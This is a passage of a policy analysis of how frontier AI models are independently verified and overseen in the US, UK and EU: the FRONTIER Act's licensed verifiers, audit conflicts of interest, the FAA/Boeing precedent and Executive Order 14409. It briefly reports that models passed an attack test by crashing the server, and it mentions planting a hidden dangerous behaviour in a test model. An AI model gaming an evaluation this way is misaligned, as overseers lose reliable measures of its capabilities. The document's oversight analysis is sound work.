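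This definition also requires technical assessors to make an economic and moral judgment. An expert in biological weapons has no special skill in valuing a model's benefits to its customers. The definition allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, even if the people exposed to the risk are not the ones who benefit.

The IVO's access rights are much stronger than those in the voluntary agreements between developers and NIST's testing center. On request, a developer must give the IVO timely access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems that the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO's report must describe any material limit on access. The assessment also covers models that a developer uses only internally. An IVO could therefore have asked Anthropic for the configuration records that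 showed the company's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms.

### Reports and deadlines

| Document | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IVO's assessment report | At least every six months | Under Secretary and developer, simultaneously |
| Developer's account of its corrections | 14 days after it receives the report | IVO |
| IVO's opinion on those corrections | 7 days after it receives the account | Developer |
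| Developer's post-assessment report, including that opinion | 30 days after it receives the assessment | Under Secretary |
| Summary and redacted assessment | 30 days after the developer receives it | The public |
| IVO's supplemental report, if an earlier finding no longer holds | 7 days after the IVO decides this | Under Secretary and developer, simultaneously |
| IVO's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the IVO identifies it | Secretary of Commerce |

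The Under Secretary would receive the assessment at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't soften the official copy first. By contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of METR's work on Opus 5.5 before publication. The public would see a redacted version of the assessment, with a reason for each type of redaction. The Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

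The July text does not clearly require a developer to carry out the IVO's corrections. The developer must report what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO must give an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer could file both documents on time, even if the opinion is unfavorable, and keep the model on the market.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals after new findings. If an IVO found weak safeguards but no imminent catastrophic risk, the government would have few ways to act. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, outlined changes on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the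 Infrastructure?* (2026).

### How an IVO would lose its license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan so far that it could not do its job properly.
- A material change compromised its independence from the industry.
- A model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation.
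- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the bill, such as reporting on time.

An IVO could keep its license after a model's failure if it had identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and could show that the developer's inaction caused the failure. This rule rewards thoroughness, but it may also lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

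A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or misrepresented facts in its post-assessment report would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

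Section 5, which governs IVOs, forbids them to make knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO even for willful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would risk little beyond losing its license.

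### Compliance and adequacy

The bill also requires a narrower annual audit of whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published framework. The auditor doesn't need an IVO license but must show competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. It must describe and explain material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

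Anthropic's change to its CB-2 threshold shows how an audit differs from verification by an IVO. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests its framework required, applied the wording then in force, and published a reason for the change within the bill's 30-day limit, and the company would pass if it had done so. An IVO would have to judge whether "functionally substitutes" for scarce expertise is a safe threshold, and whether the safeguards are strong enough for models just below it.

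Auditors can judge compliance more reliably than adequacy, because they can compare a developer's records with its written promise. But a developer with a vague framework can easily pass. Judging adequacy avoids this problem, but two competent IVOs could disagree about the same evidence. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standards. This demand is reasonable for compliance audits, but applying it to IVOs would delay their work until somebody wrote standards for frontier testing, which don't yet exist.

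Neither assessor can rely on records alone, because a misleading record may look complete. Employees often know what is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But its definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as stolen model weights or loss of control, and would usually exclude a skipped test or a pressured assessor. The June draft had included whistleblower protections (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

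### Three invented companies

All the bill's duties concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

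Suppose that three companies have each trained a frontier model:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, with a popular chatbot | $9 billion | $25 billion | Very large | Annual audit and continuing IVO assessment |
| B, with a growing business | $3 billion | $15 billion | Large | Annual audit |
| C, a research company with almost no sales | $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only | None required |

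All three would have to publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model and notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Only A would need an IVO. C spends enough for the top tier, but its revenue is too low for it to qualify as large. C might still build the most dangerous model of the three and use it internally for years.

King identifies this loophole at the top tier and proposes that either revenue or spending should be enough to place a company in that tier. With his change, B and C would both need an IVO. He also criticizes the computing threshold, which the Under Secretary may raise but not lower. A company that found a way to train an equally capable model using less computing power could avoid every duty in the table. He suggests allowing the threshold to be lowered as well, and also covering models that score well enough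 on designated benchmarks.

### Status in December 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which the House referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill was still in committee in early December. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first and it becomes law.

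Trahan may introduce her revision without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would expand independent verification and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Under the July text, states could not impose new duties on developers regarding outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the revision would instead let more protective state laws survive. Trahan's office had released only a summary of the revision by the end of November.

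Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the revision's chances in the House. Any bill would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### State bills and voluntary schemes

Illinois has already enacted part of this system with SB 315, which made it the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws that the July text was meant to preempt, so passing that version could have removed the audit requirement before any audits took place.

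Other proposals give government a different part in choosing assessors:

| Arrangement | Who approves the assessor | What the assessment does for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Commerce Department, for IVOs | Fulfils a legal duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | No federal licensor | Fulfils a legal duty from 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | State attorney general | Gives a certified developer some protection in lawsuits |
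| California AB 1405, introduced in 2025 | Auditors enroll in a state register | No certificate of the developer's safety |
| VET AI Act, introduced in 2024 | Nobody; NIST would write voluntary guidelines | Shows use of a recognized method |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No public licensing process | Fulfils a voluntary promise |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | No public licensing process | Fulfils a voluntary promise |

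SB 813 would have protected developers against claims for injury and property damage if they chose to be certified by an approved private body. This protection could attract companies that no law requires to take part, but it would also make a lenient certificate valuable to them. The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the verifier instead, so a developer could not use a favorable assessment as a defense against an injured person's claim.

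AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Customers can use a register to check for past complaints, but enrolling does not test an auditor's competence. The VET AI Act would have directed NIST to write guidelines for internal and external checks, and an advisory committee to recommend qualifications for the people who perform them. That work could supply some of the detail that the FRONTIER Act leaves to future rules.

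In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dismissed a troublesome auditor would break a public promise but would not face the FRONTIER Act's daily fines.

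Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately promised that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems that would never appear in a system card, such as an unrecorded change to a filter or a rushed approval, but they could also come to depend on the goodwill of the staff they work with. The pledge's value depends on whether these evaluators can choose what to examine and publish their findings without approval, and on who can end their placement.

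### Could NIST's laboratory accreditation help?

NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) already checks the competence of private laboratories. A laboratory applies for accreditation in particular test methods, pays fees and must meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence and impartiality. Technical experts visit the laboratory, examine its records and watch its staff perform tests. The experts return about every two years. In many fields the laboratory must also pass proficiency tests, in which it measures a sample and the program compares its result with a known value or with other laboratories' results.

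Licensing could follow the precedent of voting-machine testing. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST evaluates private laboratories and recommends those competent to test voting systems. The Election Assistance Commission then decides which to accredit. The Commerce Department could similarly have NVLAP examine a laboratory's technical skill and the Under Secretary decide whether it is independent enough for a license.

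Government can also check individual test results, as it does for cryptographic products. Vendors choose and pay an NVLAP-accredited laboratory to test a product, but a joint US and Canadian program reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. This review limits the benefit of hiring a lenient laboratory, though vendors have at times waited more than a year for it. A delay that long would be unworkable for an AI model whose successor may appear within weeks.

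NVLAP can accredit a laboratory for a test only if the test has a defined method to examine. Running a fixed set of chemistry questions under specified conditions could qualify. NVLAP could also test laboratories' proficiency by training a hidden dangerous behavior into a small model and checking whether they find it. A skilled IVO would find such accreditation useful for its subcontractors, especially those that only run tests.

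Unlike a laboratory test, assessing whether a company's governance and safeguards are adequate combines measurements with judgments about staff, incentives and acceptable risk, and there is no reference sample with a known answer. An accredited laboratory might run every biological test correctly and still not know whether the developer's managers would act on the results. Accreditation could be one condition for an IVO license, but it should not replace the Under Secretary's own assessment of the applicant.

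### When developers choose and pay their assessors

An IVO has a reason to avoid reporting bad news if its client can replace it. Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, who wants state legislation on AI safety, said at the December panel that the state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent this conflict of interest in mandatory audits.

The July text bars a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Section 5 has no equivalent ban for IVOs and leaves these matters to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules. Even if those rules copied the ban, a developer could pay an IVO in full for an unwelcome report and hire a different one the following year.

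Audits can be unreliable when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers moved some plants to a system with randomly assigned auditors, fees paid from a central pool, and repeat measurements to check the auditors' work. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the main result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

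The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to validate earlier findings, which is something like the repeat measurements. Congress could add the rest by having developers pay into a fund and letting the Under Secretary assign a qualified IVO for a fixed term. Developers would object that an assigned IVO might not understand their systems, and they could be right about highly specialized work. Congress could let them challenge an assignment because the IVO lacks skill or has a conflict of interest, but not because it is strict.

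Repeat checks would also work less well for AI than for smoke. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but a second IVO might judge a safety framework differently even if neither IVO was lenient. Repeat checks would be most useful for confirming facts, such as whether the first IVO read the relevant logs or reported every test.

### The supply of assessors and the cost to small developers

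The people best able to judge a frontier developer often have worked for one or earned fees from one, and many still do. King expects former company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes to start IVOs once there is a market. That is plausible, but former engineers may still own shares in their old employers, and a new firm has no record for the Under Secretary to examine.

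Under the bill, very large developers would not need an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. IVOs could subcontract specialized work, such as chemistry tests, but would remain fully responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

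These provisions don't guarantee enough capacity. If nobody qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. If one organization qualified and had room for only one client, the period would start for every existing very large developer, and all of them might compete for that organization a year later. The Under Secretary would then be under pressure to license weaker applicants. A better rule would start the period only when licensed IVOs could serve every covered company.

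The cost to small developers is a strong objection to a rule that covers everyone, but a weaker one to this bill. If an annual audit cost $2 million, it would equal 12% of average annual revenue for a company that had just reached the large tier with $50 million in revenue over three years. But the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over that period, and the audit would add only about 0.6% to that spending. An IVO that charged $10 million a year would cost a company at the bottom of the top tier about 0.3% of its AI spending.

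Schruers's stronger argument about small companies is that following different rules in different states is costly. A national audit format could reduce this cost while still letting states require more evidence. The bill's high thresholds already exempt most AI companies, but they also leave out developers like Company C.

### Does competition reward leniency?

Fathom, which supports the bill, wants a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Competition could encourage IVOs to develop faster tests, better ways to read logs and more useful advice. King argues that each IVO would want a reputation for good work, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive one.

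Developers would favor IVOs that work quickly and charge little. They would favor rigorous ones only if customers, insurers or the government gave them a reason to, because the people most at risk from a poor assessment are outsiders who did not choose the IVO. The market would also be small. An IVO with two very large clients could lose half its income by offending one of them, so it would have to take the risk of losing a client seriously even if the developer never openly threatened to leave.

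King replies that the Commerce Department can revoke the license of an IVO that does biased or shoddy work, but the department must first detect that work. Waiting for a disaster to reveal it would be unacceptable, and it would also be ineffective. If a lenient IVO's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, about a century would pass, on average, before one exposed the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to look for leniency in the IVOs' reports by comparing their methods and findings and repeating some of their work.

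IVOs can therefore compete more safely on methods than on standards of acceptable risk. The government could let them choose how to test a safeguard while requiring all of them to report the same facts and apply the same minimum standard. It could also publish how often each IVO found serious weaknesses, along with the type of client. The Under Secretary could then look first at IVOs with low rates, though a low rate would not prove leniency, because careful developers might choose the same IVO.

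### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated parts of aircraft certification to the private sector. Under its system for large manufacturers, Boeing employees examined much of Boeing's design work on the FAA's behalf. The Boeing unit that did this had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

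Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not been fully aware of the changes. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents, so the agency did not have all the information it needed to judge the risk.

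In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's conduct and weak FAA oversight. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, even though some of the Boeing employees who acted for the agency knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they perceived potential undue pressure.

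One inquiry, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue, with improvements. Modern aircraft require far more specialized work than the FAA could do alone, and aviation had become very safe while the agency was delegating much of that work. The 737 MAX evidence therefore counts most strongly against delegation where the government no longer knows enough to question its delegates.

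IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's unit in one important way, because their staff would not work for the company they assessed and its managers could not deny them promotions. But Boeing's failure to explain how MCAS had changed suggests a weakness in the bill's access rules. The July text requires a developer to provide information when its IVO asks for it, but not to report every important change unprompted, and an IVO can't ask about changes it doesn't know of. Requiring developers to notify their IVO before they alter a safeguard, expand a model's permissions or change a test threshold would close much of this gap.

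Congress responded to the crashes with a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over who joins manufacturers' delegated units and prohibited interference with the units' work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had restructured its unit to give members more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them, especially through pay and promotions. An IVO's separate payroll would prevent this kind of retaliation, but a developer could still retaliate by not renewing the IVO's contract.

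## Combining testing, standards and enforcement

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the private verifiers of AI companies and let it suspend or restrict development that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The department already houses NIST and has a legal duty to promote American commerce and manufacturing. It would therefore promote AI companies while also helping to write the test methods, licensing their verifiers and restricting dangerous models.

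Some of these duties support each other and some conflict. Existing government bodies combine them in very different ways. Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear power in 1974.

### The case for combining duties

Writing a test of hacking ability takes much the same skill as running it and interpreting the result. Few people have that skill, and if three agencies compete for them, each may end up with too few. Testers also find faults in a method by using it. When researchers at CAISI found that models had passed an attack test by crashing the server, their own office could correct the task. If a separate committee had owned the test, the researchers would have had to wait for the committee to revise it.

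Legal power also gives a tester better evidence. A body that relies on consent sees only what the developer agrees to show, and a refusal is hard to interpret because the company may be hiding something or may just be busy. A regulator can make refusal itself an offense and then penalize a company for withholding records without proving what they contain.

Combining these duties also makes it more likely that someone will act on a finding. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The agency can also order a recall, so fixing a dangerous car does not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. CAISSI, by contrast, can only report a dangerous result to the developer and to other agencies.

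The car agency also has the advantage of buying its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse the test or send a specially prepared car. AI testers can't do the same because no one sells frontier models with their safeguards removed. They would need a legal right of access to have the same advantage.

### The case for separating them

People may report more to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report hazards and near misses, but it soon recognized that its power over their licenses would discourage them. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

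The safeguard tests of 2025 fit this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British testers unprotected models, prototypes and live classifier scores that no law required them to share, but nobody knows what they would have given a regulator. A company also differs from a pilot because its lawyers can review each disclosure and may fear that a friendly tester will pass the material on. The argument is convincing for security flaws, which both sides want to fix. It is much weaker for finding out whether a company broke its own rules, because a company that broke them has little reason to volunteer the evidence.

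A body that writes a test and also applies it may not notice its own mistakes. Suppose an agency's hacking test contains a faulty task that no model can complete. Every model will then look slightly safer than it is, but the agency's reports will still be consistent with one another. Outsiders can catch such an error if the agency publishes its method, lets developers appeal or has a second laboratory repeat the work. These checks don't require a separate agency, but secrecy makes them much harder.

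Promotion and policing conflict more directly. An office that is supposed to help an industry succeed has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and it can do so without changing any scores by choosing which models to test and which reports to publish. Most of the assessments CAISI has published since 2025 concern Chinese models. This could be because anyone can download those models and the American results are confidential, or because CAISI wants to protect American developers from embarrassment. The record fits either explanation, and this ambiguity is a drawback of giving one office both jobs.

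### Four designs

| Design | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | The center, with NIST and outside partners | The center, with other agencies for classified work | The developer and security agencies; the public if the center publishes | The developer |
| UK AISI | The institute | The institute | The developer and the UK government; the public for selected results | The developer |
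| EU AI Office | The developer, guided by a code of practice and later by outside standards; the Office for its own evaluations | The developer; also the Office or experts it appoints | The Office and the developer; the public if the Commission publishes | The European Commission |
| Executive Order 14409 | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The government, with the NSA's director making the determination | Participating agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer, on paper |

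CAISI combines testing with promotion more openly than the others. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, and expects it to help ensure American dominance of international standards and oppose burdensome foreign rules. If a European regulator wanted to require a safety test that CAISI's own scientists considered sound, the center would have to judge the test on its merits and also decide whether to lobby against it. Publishing a finding that leading American models failed the test would help the European side.

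The center has no power to approve models, which limits the damage this conflict can do. It influences others mainly through information, though, and the conflict could still distort what it chooses to study or say.

### UK AISI's lack of legal powers

No British statute requires developers to submit frontier models to UK AISI, and the institute cannot demand a model or order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. British regulators can act against particular uses of AI, such as unlawful processing of personal data, but their powers don't give the institute a right to test a model before release.

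This has left the institute dependent on a foreign government as well as on companies, although it has still become one of the best-informed public testers. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies are American and the United States wants to secure its own systems first.

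Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and it announced that the model was available only to a group of US organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Political pressure appears to have prevented the institute from getting access to Mythos 5.1, although trust had preserved its access to other models.

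A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in the United Kingdom, but it would have little effect on a model that a company kept in the United States. The law would also make the institute more like a regulator, and developers might then voluntarily share fewer prototypes and internal documents.

### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious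 incidents.

To investigate a developer, the Office first asks it for documents and information. If these do not show whether the developer complies, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation by alerting the Office to a risk.

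After an investigation, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the company, including for denying access to a model, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

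Separate bodies write most of the requirements. European standards organizations develop technical standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. Until such standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts completed in July 2025. The separation is incomplete, because the AI Office organized the drafting and the Commission judged the code adequate. But the drafts were public, and companies, researchers and campaigners could comment on them.

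The Office also promotes European AI. Some of its units support research, innovation and the use of AI in industry, while others supervise developers. Its conflict of interest is milder than CAISI's because the companies that build the strongest models are mostly American, so the Office has less reason to protect them. Critics of the Act might worry that the Office is instead biased against those companies.

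On paper, this design gives an evaluator the strongest position of the four. The Office can get evidence against a developer's will, hire outsiders to examine it and act on their findings, and a court can correct the Commission. In practice, much depends on whether the Office can recruit people able to question a developer's engineers. Its enforcement powers were four months old in early December 2026, so there was little experience to judge them by. The powers also depend on the EU market, so they would probably not cover a model offered only to selected American organizations.

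### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after earlier withdrawing from a planned signing. It concerns models with advanced abilities to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with White House officials and NIST:

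1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

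The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It also states that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

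The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications and protects sensitive government systems. Its role in the order is slightly unclear. The three agencies jointly develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, but the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) interprets it as also covering the decision on each model, which the order assigns to nobody else.

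There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which employs specialists in finding software flaws and knows which attacks would threaten government systems. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But the NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so a model that finds them is useful to it. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is therefore a prospective user of the models it judges, which makes its review partly a second-party check.

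The order's scope is also narrow. A review under it could test a developer's claim about hacking ability, but not Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on novel weapons. Even within cybersecurity, a model below the threshold may be dangerous, and a covered model may have excellent safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dangerous models could escape proper review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

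### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. A White House official said talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

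The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September. CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework remained secret. The unknowns he listed included which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

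This secrecy limits how much the reviews can help verify safety claims. When Altman says that the government reviewed Astra, the public learns that OpenAI cooperated, but not what the reviewers tested, how the model scored or whether anyone objected to its release. A competitor could skip the review without the public knowing.

Hickok also says oversight is missing inside government. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. She also sees no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Some of this would be easy to fix. The government could keep the test questions secret while publishing how many models it reviewed, how many it designated, how long each review took and what general kinds of ability it measured. NIST already uses hidden photographs and a public method in its face recognition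 tests.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Several critics argue that the order has created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) cites two cases. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, because of security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

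The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. These two organizations and the Foundation for American Innovation differ considerably in politics and purpose, so their agreement carries some weight. The cases show that the government can get a release restricted, but not that every covered model faces a restriction.

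Just Security argues that the president could not have required advance approval without authority from a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a company may prefer to give way because the government is an important customer and has other means of pressure. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that if the government helps choose trusted partners, it could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware).

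If the critics are right, the arrangement has lost the main advantage of voluntary testing, developers' willingness to share information, without gaining the advantages of regulation. A developer that expects a bad result to delay its launch has a reason to show reviewers as little as possible, and the reviewers have no legal right to demand more. The developer also has no published criteria to meet and no formal way to appeal. A statute would not necessarily restrict developers more, and they would at least know what the restrictions are.

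### Outside assessors for the NSA's decisions

In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) made two recommendations for checking the NSA's work without abandoning the order. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch errors.

The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. FFRDCs are nonprofit laboratories that work under long-term contracts for US agencies. Liu names four candidates:

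- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would act as intermediaries between the developers and the deciding agencies, while federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, where an outside assessor examines a cloud service before a federal agency authorizes its use. In FedRAMP the cloud company normally pays its assessor, but FFRDCs would not depend on AI developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also already have secure facilities and technical staff. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

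She also recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or a bank cannot now tell what would qualify it for early access. Public criteria would also make it harder to exclude a company for political reasons, because the company could point to the requirements it meets.

The proposal would make the assessors more independent of developers than most private evaluators are, but it would do less to make them independent of the government. All four centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor that found a serious flaw in the NSA's benchmark would have to report it in secret to its own client, which could ignore the finding.

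The government could strengthen the check by excluding centers that the NSA sponsors, or by pairing one of them with a laboratory that the Energy Department sponsors. It could also require the assessor to send its report not only to the NSA but also to the congressional intelligence committees and an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The assessor should run some of the tests itself, because if it only reads the NSA's description of the benchmark, it could miss errors such as a model passing by crashing the server.

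### Mandatory review under the American AI Security Act

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the executive order laid the foundation for a mandatory system while disclaiming any intent to create one. Before a government can review dangerous models, it has to identify them, which it could do with a benchmark.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and some other officials. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to let the NSA examine it and explain how it had trained and tested the model and planned to deploy it.

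| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
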